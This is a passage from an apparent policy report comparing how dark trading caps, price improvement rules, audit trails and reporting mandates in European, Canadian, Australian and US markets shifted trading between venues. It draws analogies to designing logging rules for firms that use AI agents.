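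Internalising dealers, whose customers don't have to wait for another trader to arrive, took about 12% of the trading that dark pools lost. Lit markets gained almost as much, but that result wasn't statistically significant. The study doesn't trace periodic auctions or large exempt orders separately, so about three-quarters of the lost trading is unaccounted for. The 12% is therefore a minimum for displacement under this cap and isn't directly comparable with the 73%.

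For other kinds of rule, it is useful to distinguish alternatives that depend on many people moving together from those a person can use alone. A company can move its AI agent to another provider without anyone else moving, so in that respect the other provider is more like a dealer than a second dark pool.

### What the ban cost investors

Funds use dark pools to avoid moving the price against themselves, so a ban might have been expensive for them. Neumeier and colleagues measured trading costs using 58,437 orders of at least £100,000 from 989 investors. For each order, they compared the average price the investor got with the midpoint price when the order began to trade. The average cost was 0.124% of the order's value, or about £1,240 on a £1 million order.

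The researchers then compared investors who had relied heavily on dark pools with investors who had not. They found no significant difference in how the two groups' costs changed, either when the ban began or when it ended. The result was similar for large and small investors.

Periodic auctions seem to have taken over the dark pools' role. While dark pools were open, investors who sent 10% more of an order to them paid about 0.01% less for the whole order. During the ban, sending 10% more to periodic auctions was associated with a similar saving. Periodic auctions had no such advantage while dark pools were available. It's unclear from the study whether the saving came from the auctions' design or from the kind of traders who moved to them, but the second seems likely, since the design didn't change in March.

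If that is right, easy switching explains why the ban cost investors so little and helped the lit markets so little. The same could happen with a rule for AI agents. If users say a new logging duty causes them no trouble, the regulator should check how many of them still use the logged service.

The ban could also have affected everyone else who trades the suspended shares. Economists usually measure this by the spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, and by how many shares people can trade at those prices. Johann and colleagues found no significant change in either measure, but Guagliano and colleagues found narrower spreads, which would be an improvement, except in their 20-day comparison.

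Ibikunle and colleagues found that spreads widened and fewer shares were available at the best prices. They argue that dealers on the exchanges had been offering good prices partly to compete with dark pools, and no longer needed to. They also think some cautious investors trade only when they can hide their orders.

Their comparison covers only large and medium-sized British companies, which is a weakness. Among the hundred largest, 82 came under suspension and only 11 clearly did not, so most of the biggest companies could only be compared with much smaller ones. Most of the results held when the researchers repeated the test within the next 250 companies, where better matches existed, so the weakness probably doesn't fully explain the results.

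The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems. In the first group of suspended shares, Ibikunle and colleagues' basic measure of the spread rose from 0.051% to 0.054%. Johann and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than about 0.007 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a rise that small. Any harm to ordinary trading appears to have been slight.

Investors apparently expected the ban to make the suspended shares easier to trade. Those shares rose by about 0.25% relative to the others on the day after ESMA published the first list, but Johann and colleagues report that the gain had disappeared once the ban took effect.

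### What regulators did next

The law classed periodic auctions as lit venues because they publish a provisional price and volume during the auction. But how much other traders can see depends on what starts the auction. On some venues a single order can start it, which briefly signals that somebody wants to trade. On others the auction starts only when a buyer and a seller already match, so an order without a match stays invisible.

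In November 2018 ESMA asked market participants for evidence on whether traders were using these auctions to get round the caps. In its June 2019 report, ESMA examined how little information the auctions showed before trades, how short they were, how they set prices, and whether a broker could match its own customers' orders in them. ESMA decided to concentrate on pre-trade transparency and prices, and did not bring the auctions under the caps.

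The EU later replaced the two caps with a single one that has a stricter threshold but is looser in most other ways. ESMA's *Publication of the first single volume cap data* (2025) gives the new limit as 7% of a share's total EU trading over the previous 12 months. A breach leads to a suspension of three months instead of six. The first results came out on 9 October 2025. Individual venues no longer have their own limit, and FX News Group's *Cboe Europe to implement changes to Volume Cap Mechanism* reports that the cap no longer covers privately negotiated trades.

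ESMA also now calculates the cap from the transaction reports that national regulators collect, rather than from separate reports by the venues, according to Funds Europe. Incomplete venue reports had delayed the original caps and left 24 of the shares in Johann and colleagues' study uncapped for a month, so this may be one of the more useful changes.

Britain removed its cap altogether after leaving the EU, according to Global Trading's *ESMA transparency changes set to backfire, SIs say*. The EU has meanwhile tightened its rules for internalising dealers, one of the alternatives to dark pools. These dealers previously had to publish prices for only 10% of a standard trade size and must now do so for the full size. Dealers told Global Trading that they could manage this, though it might be harder to tailor their prices to individual customers.

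Periodic auctions still fall outside the cap, and the first figures under the new rule look much like those from 2018. After the October 2025 list came out, the auctions' share of "addressable" trading, roughly the trades an outside investor could have joined, rose from 6.3% to 8.1%. Dark trading fell from about 8% to 6%. One dealer told Global Trading that demand for dark trading was moving elsewhere rather than shrinking.

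At face value, periodic auctions picked up about nine-tenths of the trading that dark pools lost. But this is a before-and-after comparison over a short period, and the dealers who complain about the shift compete with the auctions for the same orders. Before the new cap began, the auctions' share was already far higher than in 2018, so some of the latest rise may continue that growth. Researchers could repeat the 2018 comparison to find out how much of the rise the new cap caused, because it again suspends dark trading in some shares and leaves others alone.

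## Comparing designs that made less visible venues less attractive

Europe's cap stopped most dark trading in a share once that trading passed a quota. Regulators in Canada, Australia and the United States left dark venues open with no limit on volume, but made small trades there less profitable or harder to arrange. A drafter can judge each rule by whether dark trading shrank, whether the lost trading moved to lit markets, and whether investors paid more.

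### How a minimum price improvement rule works

Suppose the best displayed bid for a share is $10.00, the best displayed offer is $10.01, and somebody wants to buy 300 shares immediately. Before October 2012, a trader in a Canadian dark pool could sell them at $10.009, a tenth of a cent below the displayed offer. The buyer saved 30 cents, and the seller traded ahead of everyone openly offering shares at $10.01.

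Canada's new rule let small orders trade in the dark only at a price at least one cent better than the displayed one, or half a cent better if the displayed prices were only a cent apart. In this example, the dark seller now has to accept $10.005, and the buyer saves $1.50. For most stocks, the rule exempted orders of more than 5,000 shares or $100,000 (dollar amounts for Canada are in Canadian dollars).

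An investor who wants to sell anyway can accept this, because $10.005 is still better than the displayed bid of $10.00. But a market maker, a professional who buys from one customer and sells to the next, used to earn 0.8 cents a share by buying at $10.001 and selling at $10.009. If both trades have to take place at $10.005, the profit is zero. One would therefore expect market makers to leave the dark pools and investors to keep trading with each other there.

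### Where Canada's small orders went

*Regulating Dark Trading* (Comerton-Forde, Malinova and Park, 2016) used the Canadian regulator's records, which show each trader's orders under a coded identity. It covered 92 heavily traded stocks for the seven weeks before and after 15 October 2012, when the rule took effect. The sample included only stocks also listed in the US, because Canada changed its short-selling rules for other stocks on the same day. Dark trading, excluding pre-arranged block trades, fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of dollar volume. *Should we be afraid of the dark?* (Foley and Putniņš) used a broader sample of 242 stocks and found a similar fall, from 8.5% to 5.3%.

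Nearly all of the fall came from one dark pool, whose share of trading dropped from 4.6% to 0.8%. The other large pool's share stayed at 2.5%. In the first pool, market makers supplied 88% of the trading, and individual investors traded at the prices the market makers offered. In the second, market makers supplied less than 15%, and most trades matched investors who wanted to buy or sell for their own reasons.

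The coded identities also show where the individual investors' orders went. Before the rule, 27.6% of their orders that could trade immediately did so in the dark on the first pool's marketplace. That share then fell by 18.5 percentage points. The same marketplace's lit market gained 13.6 points, and two other lit markets gained 3.4 and 1.0, so about 97% of the trading that left the dark moved to lit markets. In Europe, about half or more of the suspended trading went to less transparent venues. The Canadian estimate is a before-and-after comparison and covers only individual investors, but its difference from the European result is too large for method alone to explain.

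One reason is that a separate Canadian rule had already largely closed the obvious alternative, which was for brokers to fill small client orders themselves or sell them to dealers, as US brokers do. Some Canadian brokers later turned to dealers across the border, until regulators intervened. European traders could turn to dealers that filled orders themselves and to periodic auctions.

Who chose the venue also mattered. Most individual investors probably never heard of the rule, because their brokers decide where orders go. Brokers had a reason to pick this lit market because it charged them less than its two main lit rivals did for trading with a displayed order. On the day the rule began, the marketplace also changed its settings so that orders left unfilled in its dark pool went to its own lit market first, if that market had the best price. Comerton-Forde and colleagues can't separate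 the effect of the new setting from that of the low fee. Users of AI agents may likewise stay with whatever channel their software selects. If so, the software developer's response to a rule would matter more than the users' response.

Venue totals alone would have given the wrong answer about where the orders went. Foley and Putniņš, who name the venues, report that the dark pool Alpha Intraspread fell from 3.1% to 0.3% of trading, while its rival MatchNow rose from 4.7% to 4.9%. These appear to be the two pools in the other study. The individual investors' orders seem to have gone to the lit market run by Alpha, yet that market's share fell from 14.7% to 13.0%. Chi-X gained the most, rising from 14.1% to 20.8%. Its gain was about twice what dark trading lost, so most of it must have had another cause. Without the traders' coded identities, a regulator might easily have concluded that the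 orders went to Chi-X.

Some of the orders later moved again. In May 2013 a new lit market opened that paid brokers for trading with displayed orders, and Comerton-Forde and colleagues heard anecdotally that it received the orders that had once gone to the dark pool. In 2015 Alpha's owner redesigned its lit market with the stated aim of attracting individual investors' orders. These orders stayed in lit markets, but exchanges had found a new way to separate them from other investors' orders.

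### Who paid for the change in Canada

Individual investors lost a little. The average spread they paid stayed at about 1.5 cents, but their total saving from trading in the first dark pool fell by about a third, from $102 per stock per day. Far fewer of them traded there, though those who did saved more on each trade.

Their brokers lost more, because the exchange fee on an average trade of 350 shares rose from 14 cents in the dark pool to 98 cents on the lit market. A broker charging a flat commission of $7.99 would notice the extra 84 cents. High-speed market makers gained, since the lit market paid them a rebate for each displayed order that traded and the dark pool had paid none.

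The 2016 study also found that institutions paid about 0.19% more to complete large orders. That looks too high, since it exceeds the entire average cost of large orders in the FCA's British study, although the two studies use different benchmarks. The Canadian records didn't identify large orders, so the researchers reconstructed them from runs of purchases or sales on consecutive days. They also had no unaffected stocks for comparison. The abstract of the journal version, Comerton-Forde, Malinova and Park's *Regulating dark trading* (2018), mentions the loss to individual investors but doesn't mention institutions.

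The studies disagree about the effects on everyone else. Comerton-Forde and colleagues found that the market-wide spread did not change and that the number of shares on offer at the best prices rose by about 17% on the lit market that received most of the orders. Foley and Putniņš (2014) found harm in *Regulatory efforts to reduce dark trading in Canada and Australia*, an earlier report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. They estimated that displayed spreads widened by 5% in Canada, after allowing for trends in a market without the rule, and found no sign that people displayed more orders relative to the amount of trading.

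Their explanation is that dark market makers had been good for lit markets. A dark pool with sellers at $10.009 and buyers at $10.001 competes with the displayed prices on both sides, which pushes traders on the exchange to offer better prices. If every dark trade has to take place at $10.005, a waiting buyer and a waiting seller would trade immediately, so orders can wait on only one side at a time and much of the competition disappears.

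Comerton-Forde and colleagues object that this analysis lumps together very different dark pools. But differences between the samples explain much of the disagreement. Foley and Putniņš found that the effects largely disappeared among the most heavily traded stocks with a US listing and were stronger in smaller stocks. A rule could therefore make trading in smaller companies more expensive without harming the largest ones, which regulators and journalists watch most closely.

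Foley and Putniņš also give a daily total that probably overstates the harm. After the rule, traders saved $13,000 a day more on dark trades, while the cost of trading on lit markets rose by $372,000 a day, or nearly 19%. By comparison, they attribute a 5% rise in displayed spreads to the rule. The two measures differ, but the daily total simply compares costs before and after the rule, and must include much that had nothing to do with dark trading.

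An older Canadian rule had better results. In 1998 the Toronto Stock Exchange stopped brokers from filling their clients' orders themselves unless they improved on the displayed price. Foley and Putniņš cite research by Larrymore and Murphy that found narrower spreads afterwards. The 1998 rule targeted brokers who kept orders away from the market, whereas the 2012 rule also removed traders who had been competing with the market.

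### Australia's rule came with a larger exemption

Australia adopted almost the same price rule on 26 May 2013, and its effect on dark trading was initially just as impressive. Foley and Putniņš report that dark trading fell almost immediately from 15.2% to 9.2% of dollar volume. Before the rule, Australian dark trades could take place at the displayed price, with no improvement. Brokers ran about 21 dark pools, where they could fill clients' orders themselves, and the new rule made doing so less profitable.

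But regulators lowered the size threshold for block trades at the same time. Block trades, which were exempt from the price rule, previously had to be worth at least 1 million Australian dollars. The new threshold was 1 million, 500,000 or 200,000 dollars, depending on how easily the stock traded. A 300,000-dollar dark trade in a thinly traded stock could therefore become an exempt block trade without any change in its size, price or parties.

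Block trading rose from 9.7% to 12.5% of dollar volume. If the whole 2.8-point increase came out of ordinary dark trading, it would account for 47% of the 6.0-point fall there. The true figure could be lower, because block trading may have been growing anyway. How many traders combined smaller orders to reach the new threshold also can't be determined from the totals. The average dark trade became smaller, as one would expect if the largest ones had simply been reclassified as block trades.

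Investors seem to have paid more than in Canada. In their 2014 report, Foley and Putniņš estimate that displayed spreads widened by 19%, again compared with a market without the rule. The block threshold changed on the same day, so some of the widening may be due to the larger exemption.

Because both changes took effect on the same day, nobody can say how much dark trading the price rule alone would have moved. The drafters could have avoided this problem by changing the exemption a few months before or after the price rule.

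### The American trade-at experiment

The US tested a different restriction in the Tick Size Pilot, which ran from 2016 to 2018. The SEC mainly wanted to know whether wider price steps would help trading in smaller companies. It selected about 2,400 stocks, randomly assigned 400 to each of three groups, and left the rest under the existing rules.

In all three groups, traders had to display prices in steps of five cents instead of one. In groups two and three, trades also had to take place at five-cent steps or at the midpoint between the best bid and offer. Only group three had a "trade-at" rule, which let a venue fill an order at the best displayed price only if it was displaying that price itself, and only up to the amount it displayed. The SEC thought wider steps might push trading to venues that don't display prices, and it included group three to test whether a trade-at rule would prevent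 this.

If the best bid was $16.00 and the best offer $16.05, a dark pool could sell a group two stock at $16.05. It couldn't sell a group three stock at that price, but it could still sell at the midpoint of $16.025. The rule exempted block trades. It also exempted individual investors' orders filled at least half a cent better than the displayed price, so a wholesaler could still sell to a customer at $16.045.

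*Dark Trading Volume and Market Quality* (Farley, Kelley and Puckett, 2017) compares 661 stocks in groups two and three over the four weeks before and after the pilot began. Off-exchange trading fell from 35% to 23% of dollar volume in group three and rose slightly in group two. The drop attributable to the trade-at rule was 12.1 percentage points, about a third of the original level. Because the SEC assigned the stocks at random and both groups had the same price steps, this is stronger evidence that the rule caused the drop than the Canadian or Australian figures provide for their rules.

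Exchanges gained those 12.1 points, though some of that gain may have been in hidden orders, which Farley and colleagues count as lit. Turnover also fell by roughly 7% relative to group two, so some of the trading may have stopped, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

*Inverted Fee Venues and Market Quality* (Comerton-Forde, Grégoire and Zhong, 2017) found a smaller shift to exchanges, of 8.5 points. Its calculation controls for each stock's exchange share on the previous day, which absorbs part of any lasting change, so the difference between the two estimates is smaller than it appears.

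They were mainly interested in which exchanges gained. On a traditional US exchange, a trader who accepts a displayed price pays a fee, and the trader who displayed it receives a rebate. An "inverted" exchange does the reverse. In their example, a buyer who accepts the $16.05 offer on Nasdaq's main exchange pays $16.053 after the fee. On Nasdaq BX, an inverted exchange, the same purchase costs $16.0494 after the rebate. The difference is about a third of a cent a share, which matters to brokers with thousands of orders to send.

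In group three, inverted exchanges' share of exchange trading rose from 15% to 28%, but little of this rise seems to have come from the trade-at rule barring traders from dark pools. The share also rose in groups without the rule. Comerton-Forde, Grégoire and Zhong attribute about 7.4 points of the rise to the wider price steps and 1.3 to trade-at, and Farley and colleagues attribute 1.6 to trade-at.

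Farley and colleagues found no significant effect of the trade-at rule on spreads. Investors faced wider spreads during the pilot, but the increase was similar in both groups, so the five-cent steps probably caused it. The study found weak evidence that prices became slightly less efficient. It didn't measure the fees brokers paid on exchanges, which could have risen, as they did in Canada.

The pilot also helps explain the costs that Foley and Putniņš found. Canada's rule removed both the secrecy of some trades and the ability to trade at fractions of a cent. In the American comparison, neither group had much access to fractional prices, so the trade-at rule mainly changed where trades could match the displayed price. Spreads widened in Canada but not in the American comparison. Farley and colleagues regard the studies as complementary for this reason. Investors may have benefited more from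 the finer prices in dark pools than from the secrecy.

### Which dark trades survived

Both price improvement rules removed much more dark trading at other prices than at the midpoint. The table gives approximate percentages of total trading, which combine Foley and Putniņš's totals with their figures for the share of dark trading at the midpoint.

| | Midpoint, before | Midpoint, after | Other dark prices, before | Other dark prices, after |
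|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% | Almost none |
| Australia | 7.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 1.7% |

In Canada, midpoint trading grew by 1.9 points while other dark trading fell by 5.1. Some traders apparently kept trading in the dark and accepted the new price. A regulator who wanted more displayed orders would consider this a partial failure, but one who objected to dark sellers getting ahead of the queue for a tenth of a cent would be satisfied, because those sellers now had to give up more to do so. The trade-at rule had a similar effect, with the midpoint's share of dark trading in group three rising by almost 20 points.

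Midpoint trades survived because neither side depended on earning the spread. For a pension fund with a large order, half a cent is a small price for privacy. Some dark pools protect orders further by excluding high-speed traders. Brugler and Comerton-Forde (2025), in *Differential access to dark markets and execution outcomes*, found that trades in pools with more of these restrictions revealed less information about investors' orders. None of the three rules removed this privacy advantage.

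Large trades survived because every regulator exempted them. In the US, so did individual investors' orders that received the extra half cent.

| Test | Canada, 2012 | Australia, 2013 | US trade-at rule, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did dark trading shrink? | Yes, by about two-fifths | Yes, by about two-fifths | Yes, by about a third |
| Did the volume reach lit markets? | Nearly all of the individual investors' orders did | Partly, with up to 47% possibly becoming exempt blocks | It reached exchanges, perhaps partly as hidden orders |
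| Did users pay more? | Brokers did, and investors in smaller stocks probably did | Probably, as displayed spreads widened by 19% | Spreads show no effect, but brokers' fees may have risen |

Ordinary dark pool trading fell to zero under Europe's cap, so the cap did better than Canada's rule on the first test, but it did worse on the second. The evidence on costs was mixed. *Market quality and dark trading in the post MiFID II era* (Anagnostidis, Papachristou and Varsakelis, 2019) also reports that the suspended shares' prices became more volatile on lit markets.

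The cap and the price rules also removed different trades. Most of Europe's dark pools already traded at the midpoint, so a rule like Canada's would have left them largely unaffected. The cap shut out the investors with the strongest reasons to hide their orders, and many of them found other places to do so. Canada's rule mainly drove out market makers seeking a profit. Without them, individual investors' orders had no one to trade with in that pool, and their brokers had no strong preference for dark trading.

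Firms that use AI agents could divide in the same way. A travel firm that runs its own model to save money might return to a logged service if the price difference disappeared. A firm that does so to keep its customers' itineraries private would need a different reason to return, such as strict limits on who can read the logs.

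## Comparing designs in which reporting follows the activity

Europe's cap and the price rules in Canada, Australia and the US were all meant to change where people trade. A supervisor who mainly wants records can instead attach a reporting duty to the trade, so that the duty applies on every venue. US share trading works this way, and the supervisor still receives the orders even though about half of volume now trades off exchange. But every reporting duty has limits on what it covers, and several studies have examined what happened at those limits.

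### How a dark pool trade reaches the supervisor

The investor in the earlier example wants to buy 5,000 shares at no more than $40. Suppose the broker sends an order for 2,000 shares to a dark pool and an order for the other 3,000 to an exchange.

1. The broker reports to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) that it has received an order for 5,000 shares.
2. The broker reports that it has sent 2,000 of them to the dark pool. The pool separately reports receiving them.
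3. The pool finds a seller at $39.99. The trade goes to a Trade Reporting Facility run by FINRA and from there, as FINRA's *Can You Swim in a Dark Pool?* explains, onto the public tape.
4. The pool also reports the trade to the audit trail.
5. FINRA CAT, the company that processes the reports, matches the identifiers and gives the whole order a single number. That number also covers the 3,000 shares that went to the exchange.

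If the broker had sent all 5,000 shares to the exchange, the exchange would have reported them, not the pool. The supervisor would also have seen the waiting offer in the market data feeds, if the exchange displayed it. When an order goes to a dark pool, the supervisor loses that view of the offer but little else, and the audit trail still contains the order.

The system works across venues because the reporting duty falls on every exchange and on every broker that belongs to an exchange or to FINRA. Brokers run the dark pools, so trading in a different pool doesn't avoid the duty. Earlier systems had more gaps. According to the SEC, one audit trail from a 1996 legal settlement at first covered only Nasdaq-listed shares, and a separate one covered options.

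A separate US rule follows the trader from broker to broker. Anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. The SEC issues a number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. Trades by companies under the trader's control count towards the threshold, so a fund can't stay below it by dividing its orders among subsidiaries. The SEC can also ask brokers for data on customers who the brokers know, or have reason to know, should have registered.

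### Private rooms inside dark pools

Some dark pools now contain smaller, closed markets. The Star's *Darker than a dark pool?* (2025) describes these "private rooms" as gated venues that specify who can take part in a trade. In Global Trading's *Behind closed doors*, the head of equity trading at the fund manager T. Rowe Price says the rooms let the firm deal directly with smaller market makers that have no platform of their own. Market makers like knowing who they are trading with, because on an open exchange the other party may know more than they do.

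The public can't tell how much trading takes place in these rooms. Markets Media's *Private Trading Rooms* reports that the tape doesn't distinguish their trades from others in dark pools and similar systems. FINRA's weekly figures give only a total for each pool, so half of a pool's trading could move into its private rooms without changing any published number.

The supervisor is better placed, since a pool has to report orders and trades in its rooms to the audit trail like any others. There is also little sign that a rule created the rooms, since the reasons traders give for using them are commercial and would apply under any reporting rules. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a provider that offers some customers a separate service with different logging. A supervisor who only received the provider's total usage would not notice customers moving to that service.

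### What the audit trail costs

The US audit trail was slow to build. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved a plan in 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA reported it complete in July 2024. The 2026 budget of about $156 million is nearly three times the SEC's original estimate, but well below the $248 million that the exchanges and FINRA first approved for 2025.

Much of the overrun comes from the amount of data. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Automated quoting in options has grown especially fast. The SEC calculates that the median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

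Dividing the 2025 or 2026 budget by the 2024 volume gives a cost of between one and two dollars per million records, not counting what brokers spend on preparing their reports. The cost per record is low, but the rule's drafters had no control over how many records traders' computers would generate. An AI agent may click through dozens of pages to make one booking, so requiring a log of every click carries the same risk of uncontrolled volume. Requiring a record of each purchase instead mostly avoids that risk.

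The privacy objection is that the system collects ordinary investors' trades in one place, even if nobody suspects them of anything, and that hackers might get in. The original plan required the database to hold social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. The SEC dropped that requirement in 2020, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. The January 2026 amendment made both changes permanent and let the operators delete the older personal data.

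These changes have not ended the dispute. A class action in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the system. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the system's funding arrangement, partly because the SEC had relied on its 2016 economic analysis without updating it. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* also cites privacy and data risks. SIFMA has a financial interest in the outcome because it represents brokers, who have been fighting over their share of the bill.

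In his August 2026 letter, which Markets Media published in full, SEC chairman Paul Atkins set out a plan for the SEC to take over the system from the exchanges and FINRA. He told staff to draft a rule that would rescind Rule 613, the basis of the current arrangement. Exchanges, FINRA and brokers would then report to the SEC or to an organisation it chose. The money could come from Congress or from fees on share transactions. Atkins expected the change to take until late 2027.

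Despite the word "rescind", the SEC would keep universal reporting under the plan in the letter. Brokers would keep sending the same data, in the same formats, through the existing infrastructure. The argument is mainly about who runs the system and who pays for it, which would have been easier to settle in 2012, before the system existed.

### Companies that left the Bulletin Board

The OTC Bulletin Board was an electronic system that showed brokers' prices for shares in small companies not listed on an exchange. Many of these companies published no financial reports, and regulators blamed the lack of oversight for a surge in fraud. In January 1999 they adopted a rule that companies could stay on the Board only if they filed up-to-date reports with the SEC or with a banking or insurance regulator. They phased in the rule for companies already on the Board from July 1999 to June 2000.

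This duty depended on the venue. As the SEC's *OTC Bulletin Board (OTCBB) Eligibility Rule* (2004) explains, a company that didn't file lost its place on the Board, but brokers could still quote its shares elsewhere, for example on the Pink Sheets. Moving there didn't require the company to file anything.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, gives figures from an early version of the main study of the rule. Of 5,613 companies subject to the phase-in, 1,920 were still on the Board in June 2001. Regulators had removed about 3,600 for failing to comply. Among the companies that had not previously filed with the SEC, 74% accepted removal rather than start filing. Most of the removed companies went to the Pink Sheets, which grew from around 3,000 securities to more than 6,000.

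If all of that growth came from the Board, about five-sixths of the removed companies reappeared on the less demanding venue. This estimate is rough because it counts companies rather than trading, and there is no comparison group to show how fast the Pink Sheets would have grown anyway, but the shift was clearly large.

Yet the rule probably increased the amount of information available. Companies that had never filed and then moved to the Pink Sheets disclosed no less than before, while about a quarter of the non-filers stayed and began to publish reports. The final version of the study, *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005), found that shares in these newly compliant companies became easier to trade. So did shares in companies that had already been filing, perhaps because investors trusted the Board more after the non-filers left. The smaller companies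 that left bore significant costs.

The outcome is worse when companies that already report decide to stop. Comtrex Systems, a software company on the Bulletin Board with $6.7 million in annual revenue, announced in June 2003 that it would end its SEC registration and probably move to the Pink Sheets. It blamed the expected cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened reporting. Investors lost reports they had been receiving. A logging rule for AI agents would have the same effect if it drove users away from providers that already kept good logs.

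Larger companies that moved to the Pink Sheets still had to file the same reports, because they had a separate duty to file that did not depend on where their shares traded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Twilight Zone* (2017) explains that, until the JOBS Act changed the law, any publicly traded company with more than $10 million in assets and more than 500 registered shareholders had to file with the SEC.

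Regulators did not extend a disclosure requirement to the Pink Sheets themselves until September 2021. Price and McCrank (2021), in *U.S. 'pink sheets' in shakeup*, reported that about 2,000 of the roughly 11,000 companies there published no financial information. According to the law firm Olshan, more than 2,000 companies then moved to the Expert Market, where shareholders find it harder to buy and sell. Companies could still avoid disclosure, but doing so hurt their shareholders much more than it had in 1999.

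In trade reporting, the audit trail currently covers orders in both listed and unlisted shares, so a supervisor can follow trading even in a company that publishes nothing about its finances.

### Banks that moved euro swaps to another desk

In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments, usually payments at a fixed rate for payments at a rate that varies with the market. Before 2013, most customers arranged swaps privately with a dealer. After the financial crisis, US law required "US persons" to trade the most standard swaps on swap execution facilities, electronic venues that send a customer's request for a price to several dealers at once. The venues opened under the new rules in October 2013, and trading on them became mandatory in February 2014.

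This rule governed where people traded, not what they reported, but a reporting duty could easily have the same boundary. It applied to US persons even when the other party was foreign. The fairly broad definition of a US person included foreign businesses whose obligations a US firm guaranteed and those whose staff in the US helped arrange the trade.

Benos, Payne and Vasios (2018), in *Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity*, examined more than 600,000 trade reports from January 2013 to September 2014. They focused on large dealers with trading desks in several countries. Before the new venues opened, these dealers' US desks handled 25% of their euro swap trading with other dealers. Afterwards they handled 5%, and desks outside the US, mostly in Europe, handled the rest. Dealers that already did nearly all their trading from Europe hardly changed where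 they traded.

The US desks therefore lost four-fifths of their share to colleagues in the same banks. Benos and colleagues call the resulting split between the US and European markets "artificial" for this reason. The drop began when the venues opened, while trading on them was still voluntary. Some dealers therefore seem to have moved before they had to. Total euro swap trading fell at around the same time, so some trades may have stopped instead of moving.

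Trading in dollar swaps did not move. About 80% of it involved at least one US person, so a dealer who wanted to avoid the rule would have struggled to find enough trading partners. In euro swaps, by contrast, about 80% of trading was between parties outside the US.

Customers didn't move either, even in euro swaps, and they had little reason to. The researchers estimate that trading costs for the dollar swaps under the mandate fell by 12% to 19% compared with euro swaps, saving customers about $3 million to $6 million a day. Customers also began to shop around, and the proportion who dealt with only one dealer fell from around 28% to 8%.

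The dealers probably disliked that competition. Benos and colleagues suggest that dealers moved their trades with one another to Europe to keep choosing whom they dealt with and to shut out new competitors. They say this explanation fits the evidence but don't claim to have proved it.

Moving was easy because the banks already had European desks. A multinational hotel group could respond similarly to a rule on logging agent activity by having a foreign subsidiary sign the contract with the agent's provider. The group's staff would still use the same agent for the same bookings. A rule based on who signed the contract would miss those bookings, while one based on where the guests lived would still cover them.

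The researchers could trace the shift because both desks sent their trades to the same London clearing house, a firm that stands between the two parties to a trade and guarantees payment. If two channels both need the same company, its records can still cover activity that moves between them, as a payment firm's records would cover an agent's purchases.

After Canada introduced its 2012 price rule, some brokers sent small client orders to dealers in the US. Canadian regulators had no authority over those dealers, but they supervised the Canadian brokers who chose where to send the orders, so they limited the practice by regulating the brokers. A country that can't obtain logs from a foreign AI provider could similarly place a duty on the domestic company that uses the provider.

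### Bond trades that seem to have stopped

In the US corporate bond market, by contrast, some trading appears to have ended. Since July 2002, dealers have had to report their corporate bond trades to FINRA (then called the National Association of Securities Dealers). FINRA at first published trades only in the largest and safest bonds, then added others in stages. The last group, added in February 2005, consisted of about 3,000 mostly high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrower is more likely to default.

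FINRA also kept the reports it didn't publish. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2019) uses them to compare bonds whose trades had just become public with bonds whose trades were still private. Dealers had to report trades in both groups, so the study isolates the effect of publication.

Publication reduced the number of trades by 11.7% overall and by 71.1% in the last group. The lost trades in that group were mainly those under $100,000, although supporters of the rule had expected small investors to trade more once they could see what others were paying.

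These trades can't have moved to an unreported dealer or exchange on any scale, because almost all corporate bond trading took place through dealers, who had to report it. But investors could have switched to a different product. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, had no comparable publication rule until after a 2010 law, and FINRA didn't start publishing trades in certain privately placed bonds until 2014. The estimates count only trades in the affected bonds, so an investor who switched products looks the same as one who stopped trading. Few people making small bond trades would have turned to credit default swaps, so most of them more likely stopped trading than switched.

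Oddly, trading fell even though it had become cheaper. The cost of a "round trip", in which a dealer buys a bond and then sells the same amount, fell by 18.5% on average and by 22.9% in the last group. Dealers' revenue fell by about $695 million a year. Before the rule, opponents warned that dealers would be less willing to hold rarely traded bonds if they earned less from them. The fall in small trades is consistent with that warning but doesn't confirm it.

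The 71.1% figure is also hard to reconcile with Asquith and colleagues' other estimates. They found no significant change in the total value traded, and they estimate that average trade size in the last group rose by only 4.3%. If the number of trades fell by 71% and their total value stayed the same, the average trade should have more than tripled in size. The estimates come from separate calculations, which may weight bonds differently, and the one for total value may be too imprecise to detect a fall. Many small trades probably disappeared, but it is less certain that 71% of trading activity did.

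Evidence from municipal bonds, which US states and cities issue, supports the same conclusion. Asquith and colleagues cite research by Brancaccio, Li and Schürhoff, which found that a similar publication rule reduced trading in uninsured municipal bonds but not in insured ones.

FINRA made some concessions to dealers who feared that publishing large trades would help others trade against them. For rarely traded high-yield bonds, it at first delayed publication of trades above $1 million by two or four business days. It ended these delays in January 2006, but in 2018 it was still withholding the exact size of such trades from the public for six months. FINRA itself had the full details throughout. A rule for AI agents could similarly give supervisors complete records promptly and publish only delayed or rounded figures. That would remove one reason for honest companies to leave monitored channels,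 though not their worry about what the supervisor might do with the records.

### Which boundaries leaked

| Boundary | Where activity crossed it | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Most companies that left the Bulletin Board went to the Pink Sheets | Orders sent to a dark pool still enter the audit trail, and so do those in its private rooms |
| Legal entity | Banks used their European desks for euro swaps | The large trader rule counts companies under the same control, though its effect is unmeasured |
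| Country | Dealers' euro swap trading with one another left the US, and some Canadian orders went to US dealers | Dollar swaps and customers' euro swaps stayed |
| Product | Unknown for bonds, because the estimates don't follow investors into other products | Listed and unlisted shares are both in the audit trail |

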